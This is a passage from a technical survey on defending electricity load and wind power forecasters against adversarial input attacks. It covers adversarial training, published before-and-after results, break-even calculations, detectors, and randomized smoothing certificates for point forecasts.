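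$$\max_{\delta}\,(r + w\cdot\delta)^2 = \big(|r| + \varepsilon\|w\|_1\big)^2 = r^2 + 2\varepsilon|r|\,\|w\|_1 + \varepsilon^2\|w\|_1^2$$

The first term is the ordinary loss, and the other two penalise large weights. The middle term scales with |r|, so its penalty is stronger on data that the model fits badly. Anderson and colleagues cite a 1997 proof that least squares with a penalty on the weights has the same solution as a robust optimisation problem.

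A small example shows the cost. Suppose temperature is either 5 °C above or 5 °C below average, demand rises by 40 MW per degree, and other causes add or subtract 100 MW, with all four combinations equally common. If the fitted slope is w and the radius is ε (in °C), the mean squared worst-case error is

$$(100 + \varepsilon w)^2 + 25\,(40 - w)^2$$

for slopes between 20 and 40. Minimising it at each radius gives:

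| Radius (°C) | Fitted slope (MW/°C) | Clean RMSE (MW) | RMSE under attack (MW) | RMSE under attack with a slope of 40 (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 34.6 | 104 | 137 | 140 |
| 3 | 20.6 | 139 | 189 | 220 |
| 6 | 0 | 224 | 224 | 340 |

Clean accuracy falls because demand rises by 40 MW per degree, so with a slope of 34.6 the model forecasts 27 MW too little on a warm day and 27 MW too much on a cold one. Beyond a radius of 5 °C, which is as large as the temperature variation, the best robust forecast is average demand at every temperature.

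At 1 °C, adversarial training is not worthwhile because it raises clean error by 4 MW and lowers error under attack by only 3 MW. It helps more when a model has large weights that cancel each other. For example, a model might continue the recent trend by multiplying the last hour's load by 1.5 and the previous hour's by −0.5. The absolute weights sum to 2, so changing the two readings by 100 MW in opposite directions would move the forecast by 200 MW. Weights of 1 and 0 would halve that but ignore the trend. Neural networks behave roughly like linear models within a small enough radius, so adversarial training tends to make their forecasts less sensitive to each input in the same way.

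### What the attack should maximise

Heinrich and colleagues measure the error against the true value, as in the objective above. The alternative is to measure how far the forecast moves from its clean value, and to add the clean error so that the model still has to forecast well:

$$\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x), y\big) + \lambda \max_{x'\in S(x)} \big\|f_\theta(x') - f_\theta(x)\big\|^2$$

The choice between training on error and training on movement matters when an attack can move the forecast further one way than the other. In the earlier example, the forecast is 200 MW too low, and an attack can raise it by 300 MW or lower it by 50 MW. Training on error uses the drop and ignores the larger rise. Training on movement uses the rise, so it fits a requirement that limits how far the forecast can move. Training on movement also needs a random start for PGD, because the gradient of the movement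 is zero at the clean input.

Xu and Teng cover both directions by training on three losses at once:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}} + \beta_{\max}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{up}} + \beta_{\min}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{down}}$$

For each sample, one attack blocks the weather inputs that raise the load forecast most, and another blocks those that lower it most. Training combines the losses under both attacks with a clean loss, which protects accuracy on untampered data. In one study, giving all three losses the same weight produced an unbalanced result, because replacing blocked inputs with zeros lowers the forecast far more than it raises it. The study suggests setting the weights β_max above 1 and β_min between 0 and 1.

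When a model forecasts a single value, an attack can push the forecast up in only one way. For a 24-hour forecast, the engineer has to choose which weighted sum of hours the attack raises. An attack on the day's total energy pushes every hour in the same direction, so training against it may leave the model vulnerable to attacks on ramps, the changes between hours. One remedy is to choose a different weighted sum for each training batch, sometimes the total and sometimes the difference between two hours.

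Heinrich and colleagues trained only on adversarial examples, which puts all the emphasis on the worst case. Minimizing a weighted sum of the clean and adversarial losses instead lets the engineer trade some robustness for accuracy on clean data.

### Steps, radius and starting weights

PGD needs enough steps of sufficient size to reach the edge of the perturbation set. Heinrich and colleagues set the step size to 2ε/T for T steps, so the total distance is twice the radius. They chose T = 100 because doubling it didn't make the attack more successful. Seven steps of the size used for T = 100 would go only 14% of the way to the edge.

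Xu, Wang and Teng (*E2E-AT*, 2024) trained a load forecaster with seven PGD steps of size 2ε/7. They later computed the exact worst-case perturbations for 15 samples and found that these did more damage than a 30-step PGD attack, so seven steps probably missed some of the more damaging perturbations during training. A second network trained to generate perturbations can replace PGD, but it also only approximates the worst case.

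Increasing the attack radius from zero to its final value early in training helps to avoid flat forecasts. When the weights are still random, a full-size attack can swamp whatever signal the network has found, and the easiest way to reduce the loss is to ignore the inputs. A linear model reaches the same weights with or without this ramp because its objective is convex, but a network can get stuck producing flat forecasts. The PGD step size should grow with the radius.

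A detector, rather than a fixed radius, can limit the attack. Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting*, stop the attack as soon as it would trigger the operator's alarm, arguing that real attackers worry more about detection than about the size of a change. The set of allowed perturbations then depends on the alarm threshold, which they tuned in one case to allow four or five false alarms a month. This limit is harder to state in degrees or megawatts, and it changes with the detector.

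Starting from a model already trained on clean data serves much the same purpose as gradually increasing the attack radius. Anand and Pappas train a state-space forecaster on one customer's hourly consumption, then repeatedly attack batches of 1,000 windows and fine-tune on the altered inputs with the true targets. Error on clean data fell slightly, which they attribute to less overfitting. Fine-tuning suits a utility that already has a good model. Training from scratch takes longer but can more easily produce a network that doesn't rely on fragile patterns.

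*Detect, Repair and Audit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) considers utilities that can't use either approach because they rely on large pretrained forecasters whose weights they can't change. Its defence instead detects and repairs suspicious inputs before the forecast.

### Training on dispatch cost

Forecast error is only a stand-in for what an operator pays, since under-forecasting load can cost far more than over-forecasting it. Xu and colleagues replace the forecast error in both the maximisation and the minimisation with the cost of running the grid:

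$$\min_\theta \;\; \alpha\, C(x;\theta) + (1-\alpha)\max_{x'\in S(x)} C(x';\theta)$$

C is the cost after two steps. The operator first solves an optimisation problem to schedule generators that meet the forecast at least cost. Once the true load is known, the operator solves a second problem to correct any mismatch at a penalty, and disconnecting customers is the most expensive correction. Training the network requires passing the gradient back through both problems. Each optimal schedule satisfies a set of equations called the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, and differentiating them shows how the schedule changes when the forecast changes slightly.

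They tested the method on a 14-node test grid with 1,000 samples of Texas load data. The radius is a fraction of each weather input's range, and all the adversarial models below trained with a radius of 0.02:

| Training | Clean cost | Cost at radius 0.01 | Cost at radius 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, on dispatch cost | 201.6 | 653.6 | 1,792.1 |
| Adversarial, on squared error | 396.5 | 676.6 | 1,278.4 |
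| Adversarial, on dispatch cost | 219.1 | 445.2 | 1,106.1 |
| Equal mix of clean and adversarial dispatch cost | 203.1 | 438.9 | 1,246.7 |

The paper labels the third row α = 1, the reverse of its formula, but the costs make sense only if that row is for training on adversarial examples alone. Training on dispatch cost beat adversarial training on squared error in every column, and the equal mix barely hurt results on clean data. The table doesn't include a model trained on squared error without adversarial examples, so it can't show how much of the 396.5 comes from adversarial training and how much from squared error.

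A forecaster trained this way also depends on the grid model used in training. Worst-case changes of up to 15% in the lines' electrical properties raised the ordinary model's cost from 201.6 to 3,468.4, while random changes of the same size raised it only to 655.5. Xu and colleagues therefore let the inner maximisation alter the line properties too.

The gradients require a smooth optimisation problem, so they don't exist for the on-or-off decisions of unit commitment. *Learning-Augmented Power System Operations* (Xu, Chu and Teng, 2025) describes a workaround in which a second neural network approximates the cost and supplies the gradient.

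### How training goes wrong

An engineer can spot most failures by plotting three errors on held-out data after each pass through the training data: the clean error, the error under the training attack, and the error under a stronger attack that training never uses, such as PGD with ten times as many steps and several random starts. The held-out data should come from separate weeks, because consecutive hourly windows overlap almost completely. Heinrich and colleagues held out the last week of each quarter for their wind-farm models.

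With a weak inner attack, the forecaster's error under the training attack soon drops close to its clean error, while its error under a stronger attack stays far above both. In image classifiers trained with a one-step attack, accuracy under PGD can collapse within an epoch or so while accuracy under the one-step attack keeps improving. This is called catastrophic overfitting. More attack steps or random starts usually fix both problems.

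Overfitting to one attack, which Shi and colleagues list among the weaknesses of adversarial training, is harder to detect because the model may also perform well against a stronger version of the same attack. The engineer can detect it only by also plotting the error under another type of attack, such as blocked inputs for a model trained on small changes to every input. If that error stays flat or rises while the others fall, the model has learned to resist only one pattern.

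A model can also overfit the training windows, so that its error under attack keeps falling on training data but starts to rise on held-out data. The remedy is to keep the weights from the epoch with the lowest held-out error under attack. Xu and Teng chose that epoch using their test set, so their reported test errors are probably slightly too low.

If the radius is too large, the forecasts lose their daily peaks, and the clean and attacked errors converge at a high level, close to the error of a model that always predicts the average, as in the 6 °C row above. Scarce data adds to the danger. Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2023) found in *Why Adversarial Training Can Hurt Robust Accuracy* that with few samples and perturbations large enough to notice, adversarial training can leave a classifier less robust than ordinary training.

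### Compute

The main expense is the inner search. Xu and colleagues count the forward and backward passes through the network as

$$\text{batches} \times (\text{PGD steps} + 1) \times \text{epochs}$$

Training with a seven-step attack takes eight times as much computation as ordinary training, and a 100-step attack takes 101 times as much. Training on dispatch cost adds the two optimisation problems to every pass. To save time, Xu and colleagues reuse gradients by repeating each batch seven times, updating the attack and the weights together each time, and dividing the number of epochs by seven. The total computation then matches ordinary training, but each attack is less thorough because the weights change during the search.

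Xu and Teng's exact search for the worst inputs to block took about 50 milliseconds per sample, or half an hour per epoch of 32,000 samples. Running the solver in parallel cut that to 1.7 minutes per epoch, or a little over four hours for their 150 epochs. Trying all 64 combinations on every sample instead would require about two million forecasts per epoch, which a graphics card can compute in seconds for a network as small as theirs.

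## What adversarial training gained and cost on load and wind forecasts

Few studies have trained an energy forecaster adversarially and reported its error both with and without an attack. Most appeared between 2020 and 2023 and used small networks, so their results can't be assumed to hold for the best current forecasters. The results also vary widely. Adversarial training cut one wind forecaster's error under attack by five sixths but barely changed another's.

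### Load forecasting with fixed attack patterns (2020)

Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2020), in *Enabling Cyberattack-Resilient Load Forecasting through Adversarial Machine Learning*, ran what they describe as the first test of adversarial training for load forecasting under cyberattack. Their network had one hidden layer of 50 units and predicted the next day's average load from the hourly loads of the past seven days. They trained it on 2004 and 2005 data from one zone of the public GEFCom2012 forecasting competition and tested it on 2006 data, where its MAPE without an attack was 7.6%.

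Their method skips the inner search for the worst input. Before training began, they altered the training inputs once, using one of three fixed patterns. A scaling attack multiplies a run of consecutive hours by a constant. A ramping attack raises the readings gradually and then lets them fall back, and a random attack multiplies scattered hours by a constant. The radius here is the multiplier together with the number of hours altered. The table gives the clean MAPE after training on scaling attacks that end at the most recent hour:

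| Hours altered, out of 168 | Readings × 1.2 | Readings × 1.6 | Readings × 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.2% | 9.1% | 9.8% |
| 6 | 9.2% | 13.3% | 16.8% |
| 10 | 11.1% | 18.3% | 24.6% |

Training on doubled readings for the latest ten hours more than tripled the clean error, probably because the network learned to rely less on the inputs that matter most for tomorrow's load. Tang and colleagues therefore capped the clean MAPE at 10% and looked for the patterns that gave the best protection within that limit. The three models they chose, one for each kind of pattern, had clean MAPEs of 9.7% to 9.8%, nearly 30% higher than the ordinary network's.

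Each adversarially trained model beat the ordinary network under strong attacks of all three kinds, including the two not used in its training. Each did slightly worse under weak attacks or none. Raising the cap on clean error to about 20% gave more protection against strong attacks but made forecasts worse under weak ones.

These results can't show how well the models would withstand PGD, because the attacks followed fixed patterns and ignored the network's weights. The strongest scaling attacks doubled a whole day of load readings, which a simple range check might catch. The patterns were also chosen partly using the test year, which makes the chosen models look slightly better than they are.

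### Blocked inputs (2023 and 2025)

Xu and Teng trained a ReLU network with layers of 40, 20 and 10 units to predict one hour's load in a metropolitan area from that hour's weather and calendar. During training the attacker could block any or all of the six weather inputs. The clean MAPE on test data rose from 6.07% to 6.95% when the operator filled the gaps with zeros, and to 6.88% with average values. The paper reports this increase as 1%, meaning about one percentage point, which is 13% to 15% of the original error.

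In most cases, adversarial training cut how far an attack moved the forecast by more than half. This finding is stronger than most attack results because the attack used an exact search for the worst combination of blocked inputs, so the drop can't come from a search that missed it. The network trained against gaps filled with zeros also resisted gaps filled with averages better than the network trained on averages did, so training against the harsher version protected against both.

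The study measured how far the attacked forecasts moved from the clean forecast, so it does not show how far they were from the true load. It also split the data at random, which put neighbouring hours with similar weather and load in both the training and test sets, so all its errors may be somewhat low.

A 13–15% rise in clean error seems a lot to accept here, because an operator can see when an input is missing. The wind power forecaster in Stratigakos and Andrianesis (2025) therefore switches between several sets of weights according to which inputs are present. When every input has arrived, it uses weights from ordinary training, so the protection does not raise the error on clean data. The other sets come from adversarial training, each for a different group of missing-data cases.

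The test used 15-minute data for 2018 from eight neighbouring wind plants in New York State. The inputs were the last three power readings from each plant, 24 in all, plus a weather-based forecast that was always available. To find a damaging combination of missing readings, the training algorithm removes the reading whose absence increases the error most, then repeats this with the remaining readings until no further removal increases the error. This takes at most 300 trials, compared with 16.8 million possible combinations, but it can miss the worst one.

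For one 100 MW plant with no data missing, a linear model had the lowest RMSE 15 minutes ahead (2.58%, against 2.76% for a neural network), but the network was better four hours ahead (14.74% against 16.73%). In the harshest test, each plant's readings dropped out at random and were missing about two thirds of the time. The error of the best adversarially trained linear model rose by 5.56 percentage points 15 minutes ahead, roughly tripling, and by 1.71 points four hours ahead. The shorter forecast loses more accuracy because it relies on the latest readings, while the longer one can use the weather forecast instead.

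Repeating the last measured value, the industry's usual method, did best when readings were missing for a single time step, but the adversarially trained models did better during longer outages. Sorting the missing-data cases into ten groups learned from the data, rather than by the number of missing readings, cut the linear model's error by 39% for forecasts 15 minutes ahead and by 7% for forecasts four hours ahead.

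Switching weights in this way works only because the forecaster can tell when data are missing. A falsified temperature looks like any other, so a forecaster facing falsified values has to use the same weights on clean and altered inputs unless a separate detector flags the altered ones.

### Wind forecasting under PGD (2023)

Heinrich and colleagues provide the clearest before-and-after comparison for falsified inputs. Their national model for Germany was a ResNet-34, a 34-layer convolutional network from image recognition, and they trained it separately on eight subsets of the data. They also trained one LSTM for each of ten Australian wind farms. Training and testing both used their 100-step PGD attack with a radius of about 0.5 m/s. The table gives the average RMSE as a percentage of installed capacity:

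| Model | Training | No attack | Random noise | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, Germany | Ordinary | 5.24 | 5.22 | 46.18 |
| Convolutional, Germany | Adversarial | 6.22 | 6.21 | 7.77 |
| LSTM, single farms | Ordinary | 12.90 | 13.01 | 15.30 |
| LSTM, single farms | Adversarial | 13.24 | 13.29 | 14.99 |

For the convolutional model, adversarial training reduced the extra error caused by the attack from 41 percentage points to 1.6. It also raised the clean RMSE by 0.98 points, a relative increase of 19%. For the LSTM, adversarial training lowered the error under attack by 0.31 points and raised the clean error by 0.34.

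The noise column shows why tests with random errors are a poor guide to how a model performs under attack. Heinrich and colleagues drew 100 random changes to each input, within the same radius as PGD, and kept the most damaging one, but the ordinary convolutional model still forecast as well as it did on clean data.

Training on untargeted attacks also protected the convolutional model against targeted ones, such as attacks meant to make it forecast a false steady rise in wind power. Targeted attacks succeeded on most test samples before adversarial training and failed on most afterwards, although some forecasts could still be manipulated. The 7.77% figure measures empirical robustness against the same attack used in training, so a stronger attack might cause a larger error.

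### Why the two wind models differ

An attacker can alter 42,500 wind speeds for each hour that the national model forecasts, but only one for each of the eight hours that a single-farm LSTM forecasts. A model with thousands of inputs can have many large positive and negative weights whose effects cancel out on ordinary weather maps, but an attacker can alter the inputs so that the effects add up.

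A rough calculation shows how much the convolutional model's positive and negative weights cancel. If the model is treated as linear and the wind rises by 0.5 m/s everywhere, the positive weights raise the forecast by P and the negative weights lower it by N, both as a percentage of capacity. According to the turbine curve, the true output changes by at most 10%, so P − N should be no more than about 10. The attack raises the wind where the weights are positive and lowers it where they are negative, which moves the forecast by P + N. Since the attack moved it by at least 41%, N must be at least 15.5. On this estimate, more than a third of the model's sensitivity has the wrong sign, so that more wind at those places lowers the forecast.

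The altered weather maps in the study fit this account, because the attack raised the wind in some places and lowered it in others. Adversarial training penalises sensitivities that cancel each other out, which removes most of the damage with a modest loss of accuracy on unaltered data.

The LSTM had little excess sensitivity to wind for adversarial training to remove. In one example, the attack needed a radius of 3.0, or about 10 m/s, before the forecast closely matched the attacker's target. The altered wind speeds also tended to follow the shape of the false forecast, as real wind would. Heinrich and colleagues took this as a sign that the model behaves in a physically correct way. When a model's response to wind is already about right, training it to respond less lowers clean accuracy and adds little protection.

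The comparison can't establish that the number of inputs is the cause, because the two models also differ in architecture, country and clean error. Separating these effects would require testing one architecture on maps of several resolutions. If the number of inputs is the main cause, regional models in commercial use may be more vulnerable than this one, because many add maps of air pressure, temperature and humidity. Heinrich and colleagues suggest scaling up robust single-farm forecasts to a whole region instead, but leave open whether this would be accurate enough.

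### The break-even share of attacked forecasts

Adversarial training costs some accuracy on every clean forecast and pays off only on attacked ones. Let C₀ and C₁ be the clean RMSE of the ordinary and the adversarially trained model, and A₀ and A₁ their RMSE under attack. If an attacker alters a share p of all forecasts, each model's average RMSE is (1 − p)C + pA. The two averages are equal when

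$$p^* = \frac{C_1 - C_0}{(C_1 - C_0) + (A_0 - A_1)}$$

For the convolutional model this gives 0.98 / (0.98 + 38.41), or about 2.5%. If the model issues a forecast for every hour of the year, adversarial training lowers the average error once attacks affect more than about 218 hours, or nine days. For the LSTM the result is 0.34 / (0.34 + 0.31), or about 52%, so adversarial training is hardly worthwhile at this radius.

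These figures depend on how the operator values errors:

| Assumption | Convolutional | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Average RMSE, as above | 2.5% | 52% |
| Average squared error, which counts large misses more | 0.5% | 49% |
| Each point of RMSE costs ten times as much in attacked hours | 0.25% | 10% |
| The disturbance is random noise, not PGD | never pays | never pays |

The third row matters most because attackers can choose when to strike. The formula treats attacked hours as a random sample of the year, but a capable attacker would wait for a steep evening ramp or a day with little spare capacity. *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration* (2025) examines one such moment, when operators use load forecasts to reconnect customers after an outage. A false forecast can lead them to reconnect more load than the network can carry, causing the restoration to fail.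 A few hours like that could outweigh a year of slightly worse clean forecasts. The share of attacked forecasts also depends on the defence, since attackers have more reason to target a model that is easy to attack.

The gain from adversarial training is smaller if operators can detect attacks. An operator would probably notice a wind forecast that is wrong by 46% of capacity and switch to a backup. If the attacker has to keep the error below 15% to go unnoticed, and the trained model's error under attack stays at 7.77%, the gain from training shrinks from 38.41 percentage points to 7.23, and the break-even share rises to about 12%.

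An operator can lose less accuracy on clean inputs by using the robust model only when a detector raises an alarm, as Tang and colleagues propose for load forecasting. If a detector flagged 80% of attacks on the German model and wrongly flagged 5% of clean inputs, the break-even share would fall from 2.5% to about 0.16%. But the other 20% of attacks would reach the ordinary model and do their full damage, and an attacker who can test inputs against the detector will look for attacks it misses.

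Xu and Teng's results don't allow the same calculation, because they include no error against the true load under attack.

### Bayesian learning as an alternative (2022)

*Robust Load Forecasting towards Adversarial Attacks via Bayesian Learning* (Zhou, Ding and colleagues, 2022) applies Bayesian training to load forecasting. Bayesian training looks for a range of plausible weights instead of a single best set, and the forecast is an average over networks drawn from that range. Zhou and colleagues prove that their method improves robustness against several kinds of attack without reducing clean accuracy. Because exact Bayesian training is slow, they also developed a faster approximation. In their experiments, it was more robust than four other robust forecasting methods and kept its accuracy on clean data.

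Averaging models can reduce their sensitivity to attacks, as a linear example shows. If one model has the trend-following weights (1.5, −0.5) from the earlier example and another has (0.5, 0.5), their absolute weights sum to 2 and 1. The average model has weights (1, 0), which sum to 1, so an attack can shift its forecast no further than it can shift the steadier model's. Averaging tends to cancel sensitivities that differ between networks while keeping the response to load and weather that they all share.

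Unlike the others, this method didn't increase error on clean data. Part of the reason may be that averaging several networks usually lowers clean error by itself, which would offset any increase from added robustness. A fair test would compare the Bayesian forecaster with an ordinary average of the same number of networks. The proof shows that robustness improves but doesn't limit how far a forecast can move, so it gives the operator no certificate.

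### Transformers and pretrained forecasters (2025 and 2026)

Transformers now lead load-forecasting benchmarks, but almost nothing published in 2025 or 2026 reports clean and attacked errors for one trained adversarially on load, wind or solar data. The nearest result is from Anand and Pappas (2026), who lowered a state-space forecaster's error under attack by up to 10%. Solar forecasting has even less published work on adversarial training than load or wind.

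Recent research has concentrated on attacks instead. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?*, attacked six time-series foundation models, which are large forecasters pretrained on data from many fields that can predict a new series without further training. Each model received 128 past time steps, and the attacker could alter between a quarter and all of them. The white-box attack was PGD with 300 steps. The black-box attack, SimBA, tries small changes in random directions and keeps those that make the forecast worse. The table gives the increase in error as a multiple of the clean error, averaged over 16 attack strengths, so 0.5 means an error 50% higher:

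| Model | Electricity, PGD | Electricity, SimBA | Solar, PGD | Solar, SimBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM | 27.25 | 1.45 | 48.79 | 3.03 |
| TimeMoE | 0.19 | 0.37 | 0.65 | 1.43 |
| UniTS | 0.18 | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.06 |
| Moirai | 0.31 | 0.06 | 1.05 | 0.72 |
| Chronos | not tested | 0.05 | not tested | 0.63 |
| TabPFN-TS | not tested | 0.53 | not tested | 1.64 |

TimesFM, Google's model, had the lowest clean error on solar data and by far the largest increase under PGD. On electricity data, its average error under attack was more than seven times average consumption, and no operator would believe a forecast that far off. Targeted attacks are the more realistic danger. When the attacker aimed for a flipped, halved, doubled or steadily drifting version of the model's own forecast, PGD closed 58% to 80% of the gap to that target.

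Low numbers in the PGD columns don't prove that a model is robust. SimBA did more damage to TimeMoE than PGD did, even though PGD uses the model's gradients and SimBA doesn't, so PGD probably failed to find the worst inputs. Zhang and colleagues suspect that TimeMoE's design, which sends each input to a few specialised sub-networks, disrupts the gradients. Chronos and TabPFN-TS convert numbers into discrete bins, which blocks standard gradient attacks, so the only evidence on them comes from weaker black-box attacks. UniTS held up best under both attacks. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to its training on several tasks at once, but they did not test that explanation separately.

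The radius is also hard to interpret because the study sets it as a multiple of the input series' variance, which has squared units. The same multiple would allow a different relative change if the load were recorded in kilowatts instead of megawatts. Comparisons between models on one dataset are therefore more reliable than claims about how small a change is enough to degrade a forecast.

Longer inputs made the models more accurate on clean data and easier to attack. When the attacker could alter half the time steps, extending the history from 128 to 512 steps increased the error under PGD more than sevenfold. This fits the explanation for the German wind model, that more inputs give an attacker more values to change. The models were most sensitive to changes in the most recent time steps, as Tang and colleagues found for their small load network in 2020. Larger models were generally more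 vulnerable to gradient attacks, although the 200-million-parameter version of TimesFM did worse than the 500-million one.

Zhang and colleagues tested no defence and list adversarial training as future work. Shi and colleagues published a defence in 2026 without reporting an adversarial-training baseline. They argue that such training takes a lot of computation for large forecasters and can overfit known attacks, but present no experiment that measures either problem for energy data.

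The detector uses six small models that each assess one kind of evidence, such as the timing of the input or the consistency of the forecast, and a seventh that combines their outputs to accept or reject the input. Reinforcement learning trains all seven together, rewarding correct decisions and penalising missed attacks, false alarms and delay. When the system rejects an input, it finds a similar stretch of clean history from the same customer and uses it to set how strongly to filter out rapid fluctuations.

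Shi and colleagues tested this on three hourly electricity datasets with two black-box attack methods. The best version had an F1 score above 0.91 for every combination of dataset and attack. F1 falls with both missed attacks and false alarms, and a perfect detector scores 1. In a comparison of ways to combine the detection results, the best version wrongly rejected 2.2% of clean inputs. Detection and repair together took about 8 milliseconds on average. This defense therefore probably harms clean forecasts much less than adversarial training, which raised load forecast error on clean inputs by 13% to 30% in the older studies, although the measurements differ too much for an exact comparison.

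Repair was less successful than detection. It reduced the gap between attacked and clean forecasts by 39% to 89% for the forecaster TimeLLM, but by only 9% to 45% for TimesFM. Repair depends on finding similar clean historical data, which is scarce in unusual conditions. In rare-event windows, it removed only 29% of the distortion in the input and made nearly one in ten of the repaired forecasts worse. Both attack methods predate the detector, so neither was designed to evade it.

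## Randomized smoothing of a point forecast

Adversarial training makes a forecaster harder to attack but doesn't guarantee a limit on how far an untried attack could move the forecast. Randomized smoothing provides such a limit for a single number, such as tomorrow's load at 18:00. It works with any network because it needs only the network's forecasts, not its weights. A utility could apply it to a commercial forecaster behind a paid interface but would pay for many extra forecasts.

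The operator makes many copies of the input x, adds fresh random noise e to each, and runs the original network, or base model f, on every copy. The smoothed model reports the mean or the median of the results:

$$g(x)=\mathbb{E}\big[f(x+e)\big]\quad\text{or}\quad h(x)=\mathrm{median}\,f(x+e),\qquad e\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

Randomized smoothing adds independent Gaussian noise with mean zero and standard deviation σ to each input value. If one unit of the standardised load history equals 1,000 MW, setting σ = 0.1 adds a typical error of 100 MW to every past reading.

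Inputs that an attacker can't reach, such as the calendar, need no noise. The others can each have their own noise level σⱼ, such as 1 °C for temperature and 5 percentage points for cloud cover. If the attack changes input j by δⱼ and has Euclidean length D, the ratio D/σ in the formulas below then becomes √(Σ(δⱼ/σⱼ)²). The base model f can also include cleaning steps, such as setting negative sunlight values to zero after adding the noise, because the guarantees hold for any f.

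### How the noise limits an attack

An attack δ moves the centre of the cloud of noisy inputs from x to x + δ. When D is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, so the base model receives much the same inputs either way. Let p be the share of noisy inputs that lead to some outcome, such as a forecast below 9,000 MW. After the attack, the share p′ satisfies

$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p)-D/\sigma\big)\;\le\;p'\;\le\;\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p)+D/\sigma\big)$$

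Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. If half of the noisy forecasts are below 9,000 MW before the attack and D/σ = 0.5, then between 31% and 69% are below 9,000 MW after it.

The proof uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma from statistics. The two clouds differ only by a shift along δ. By the lemma, among outcomes with share p, the share falls most for one that occurs on one side of a flat boundary at right angles to δ. Each cloud has standard deviation σ along δ, so this boundary lies σΦ⁻¹(p) from the centre. The attack moves the centre a distance D closer to the boundary. Dividing the remaining distance by σ and applying Φ gives the lower limit. Applying the same argument to the opposite outcome gives the upper limit.

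An operator who has received an altered input can compute the certificate around that input, and its limits also hold for the forecast from the true input if the two inputs are no more than D apart.

### The median

Chiang, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Detection as Regression*, turned this inequality into a certificate for the median. Let t be the value that a share Φ(D/σ) of the clean noisy forecasts fall below. After any attack of length D, at least Φ(D/σ − D/σ) = Φ(0) = 50% of them still fall below t, so the median can't rise above t. The same reasoning from below gives the other limit. The attacked median therefore stays between two percentiles of the noisy forecasts that the operator has already computed:

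| D/σ | Lower percentile | Upper percentile |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46% | 54% |
| 0.25 | 40% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 69% |
| 1 | 16% | 84% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 97.7% |

If the noisy forecasts follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s, the median can move by at most s × D/σ. For s = 150 MW and D/σ = 0.5, the limit is 75 MW.

For a linear forecaster, the certificate is exact. The noisy forecasts have a standard deviation of σ times the Euclidean length of the weights, so the limit is D times that length, which equals the worst case derived earlier. Smoothing does not change a linear forecast, because the noise averages out, so it proves the limit without making the forecaster more robust. In a neural network, smoothing also flattens sharp local changes that an attack could exploit.

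The median needs no assumption about the largest possible output, and a few wild forecasts barely affect it. However, its upper and lower limits can be far apart when the forecasts fall into two groups. Wind turbines shut down in storms, so near the shutdown speed a model may forecast either full output or none. If 55% of the noisy forecasts are 100% of capacity and 45% are zero, the median is 100%, but at D/σ = 0.25 the lower limit is the 40th percentile, which is zero.

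### The mean of a bounded forecast

The mean handles that storm better. Wind power always lies between zero and capacity, and the proof above works just as well for a quantity between 0 and 1 as for a share of outcomes. For any output between l and u, the smoothed mean therefore satisfies

$$g(x+\delta)\;\le\;l+(u-l)\,\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}\!\Big(\tfrac{g(x)-l}{u-l}\Big)+\tfrac{D}{\sigma}\right)$$

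with a matching lower limit that has a minus sign before D/σ. In the storm example the mean is 55% of capacity, and at D/σ = 0.25 it stays between 45% and 65%.

On ordinary days this certificate is much weaker than the median's. At D/σ = 0.25, a smoothed forecast of 50% of capacity can rise to Φ(0.25), or 59.9%. This limit depends only on the mean, so it is the same whether the noisy forecasts nearly agree or range from zero to full output. If they center on 50% with a standard deviation of 3% of capacity, the median can move by only 0.75 percentage points. Chiang and colleagues point out that the mean's limit is widest in the middle of the range. At the same D/σ, a forecast of 5% can rise to only 8.2%.

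Load has no natural upper limit as tight as a wind farm's capacity. Rekavandi, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2024) note in *RS-Reg* that clipping can bound any model's outputs. But if an operator clips load forecasts to between 4,000 and 10,000 MW, a forecast of 7,000 MW can still move by 592 MW at D/σ = 0.25, however closely the noisy forecasts agree.

### Variance and gradient

Zhang and Frank get a tighter limit for the mean by measuring how much the noisy forecasts vary. Let C be their variance, and let L be the probability density of a noisy input after the attack divided by its density before. The shift in the mean is then the average of (f − g)(L − 1) over the clean noise. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the product of the two root mean squares. These are √C and √(exp(D²/σ²) − 1), so

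$$|g(x+\delta)-g(x)|\;\le\;\sqrt{C\,\big(e^{D^2/\sigma^2}-1\big)}$$

Setting the right-hand side equal to a tolerance ε and solving for D gives the certified radius:

$$R=\sigma\sqrt{\ln\!\big(1+\varepsilon^2/C\big)}$$

Suppose that σ = 0.1, that the noisy forecasts have a standard deviation of 1.5% of load, and that the operator tolerates a movement of 3%. Then ε²/C = 4 and R = 0.1 × √(ln 5) ≈ 0.127. R is a Euclidean length, so if the model takes in 168 hourly readings and the attacker shifts them all equally, each can change by up to 0.127/√168 ≈ 0.0098. With one unit equal to 1,000 MW, that is about 10 MW per reading, a tenth of the standard deviation of the noise the operator adds.

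Zhang and Frank then add the gradient of the smoothed forecast, whose length G measures how fast the forecast changes in its steepest direction. A straight-line trend with that slope accounts for σ²G² of the variance and moves the forecast by exactly D × G. Only the rest of the variance can cause further movement:

$$|g(x+\delta)-g(x)|\;\le\;D\,G+\sqrt{C-\sigma^2G^2}\,\sqrt{e^{D^2/\sigma^2}-1-D^2/\sigma^2}$$

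In the load example, R rises from 0.127 to 0.141 if the trend accounts for 90% of the variance, and to 0.166 if it accounts for 99%. At 100% the model is linear and R is 0.2. At about 40% using the gradient does not increase R, because the trend already accounts for that share of the variance in the variance formula's worst case.

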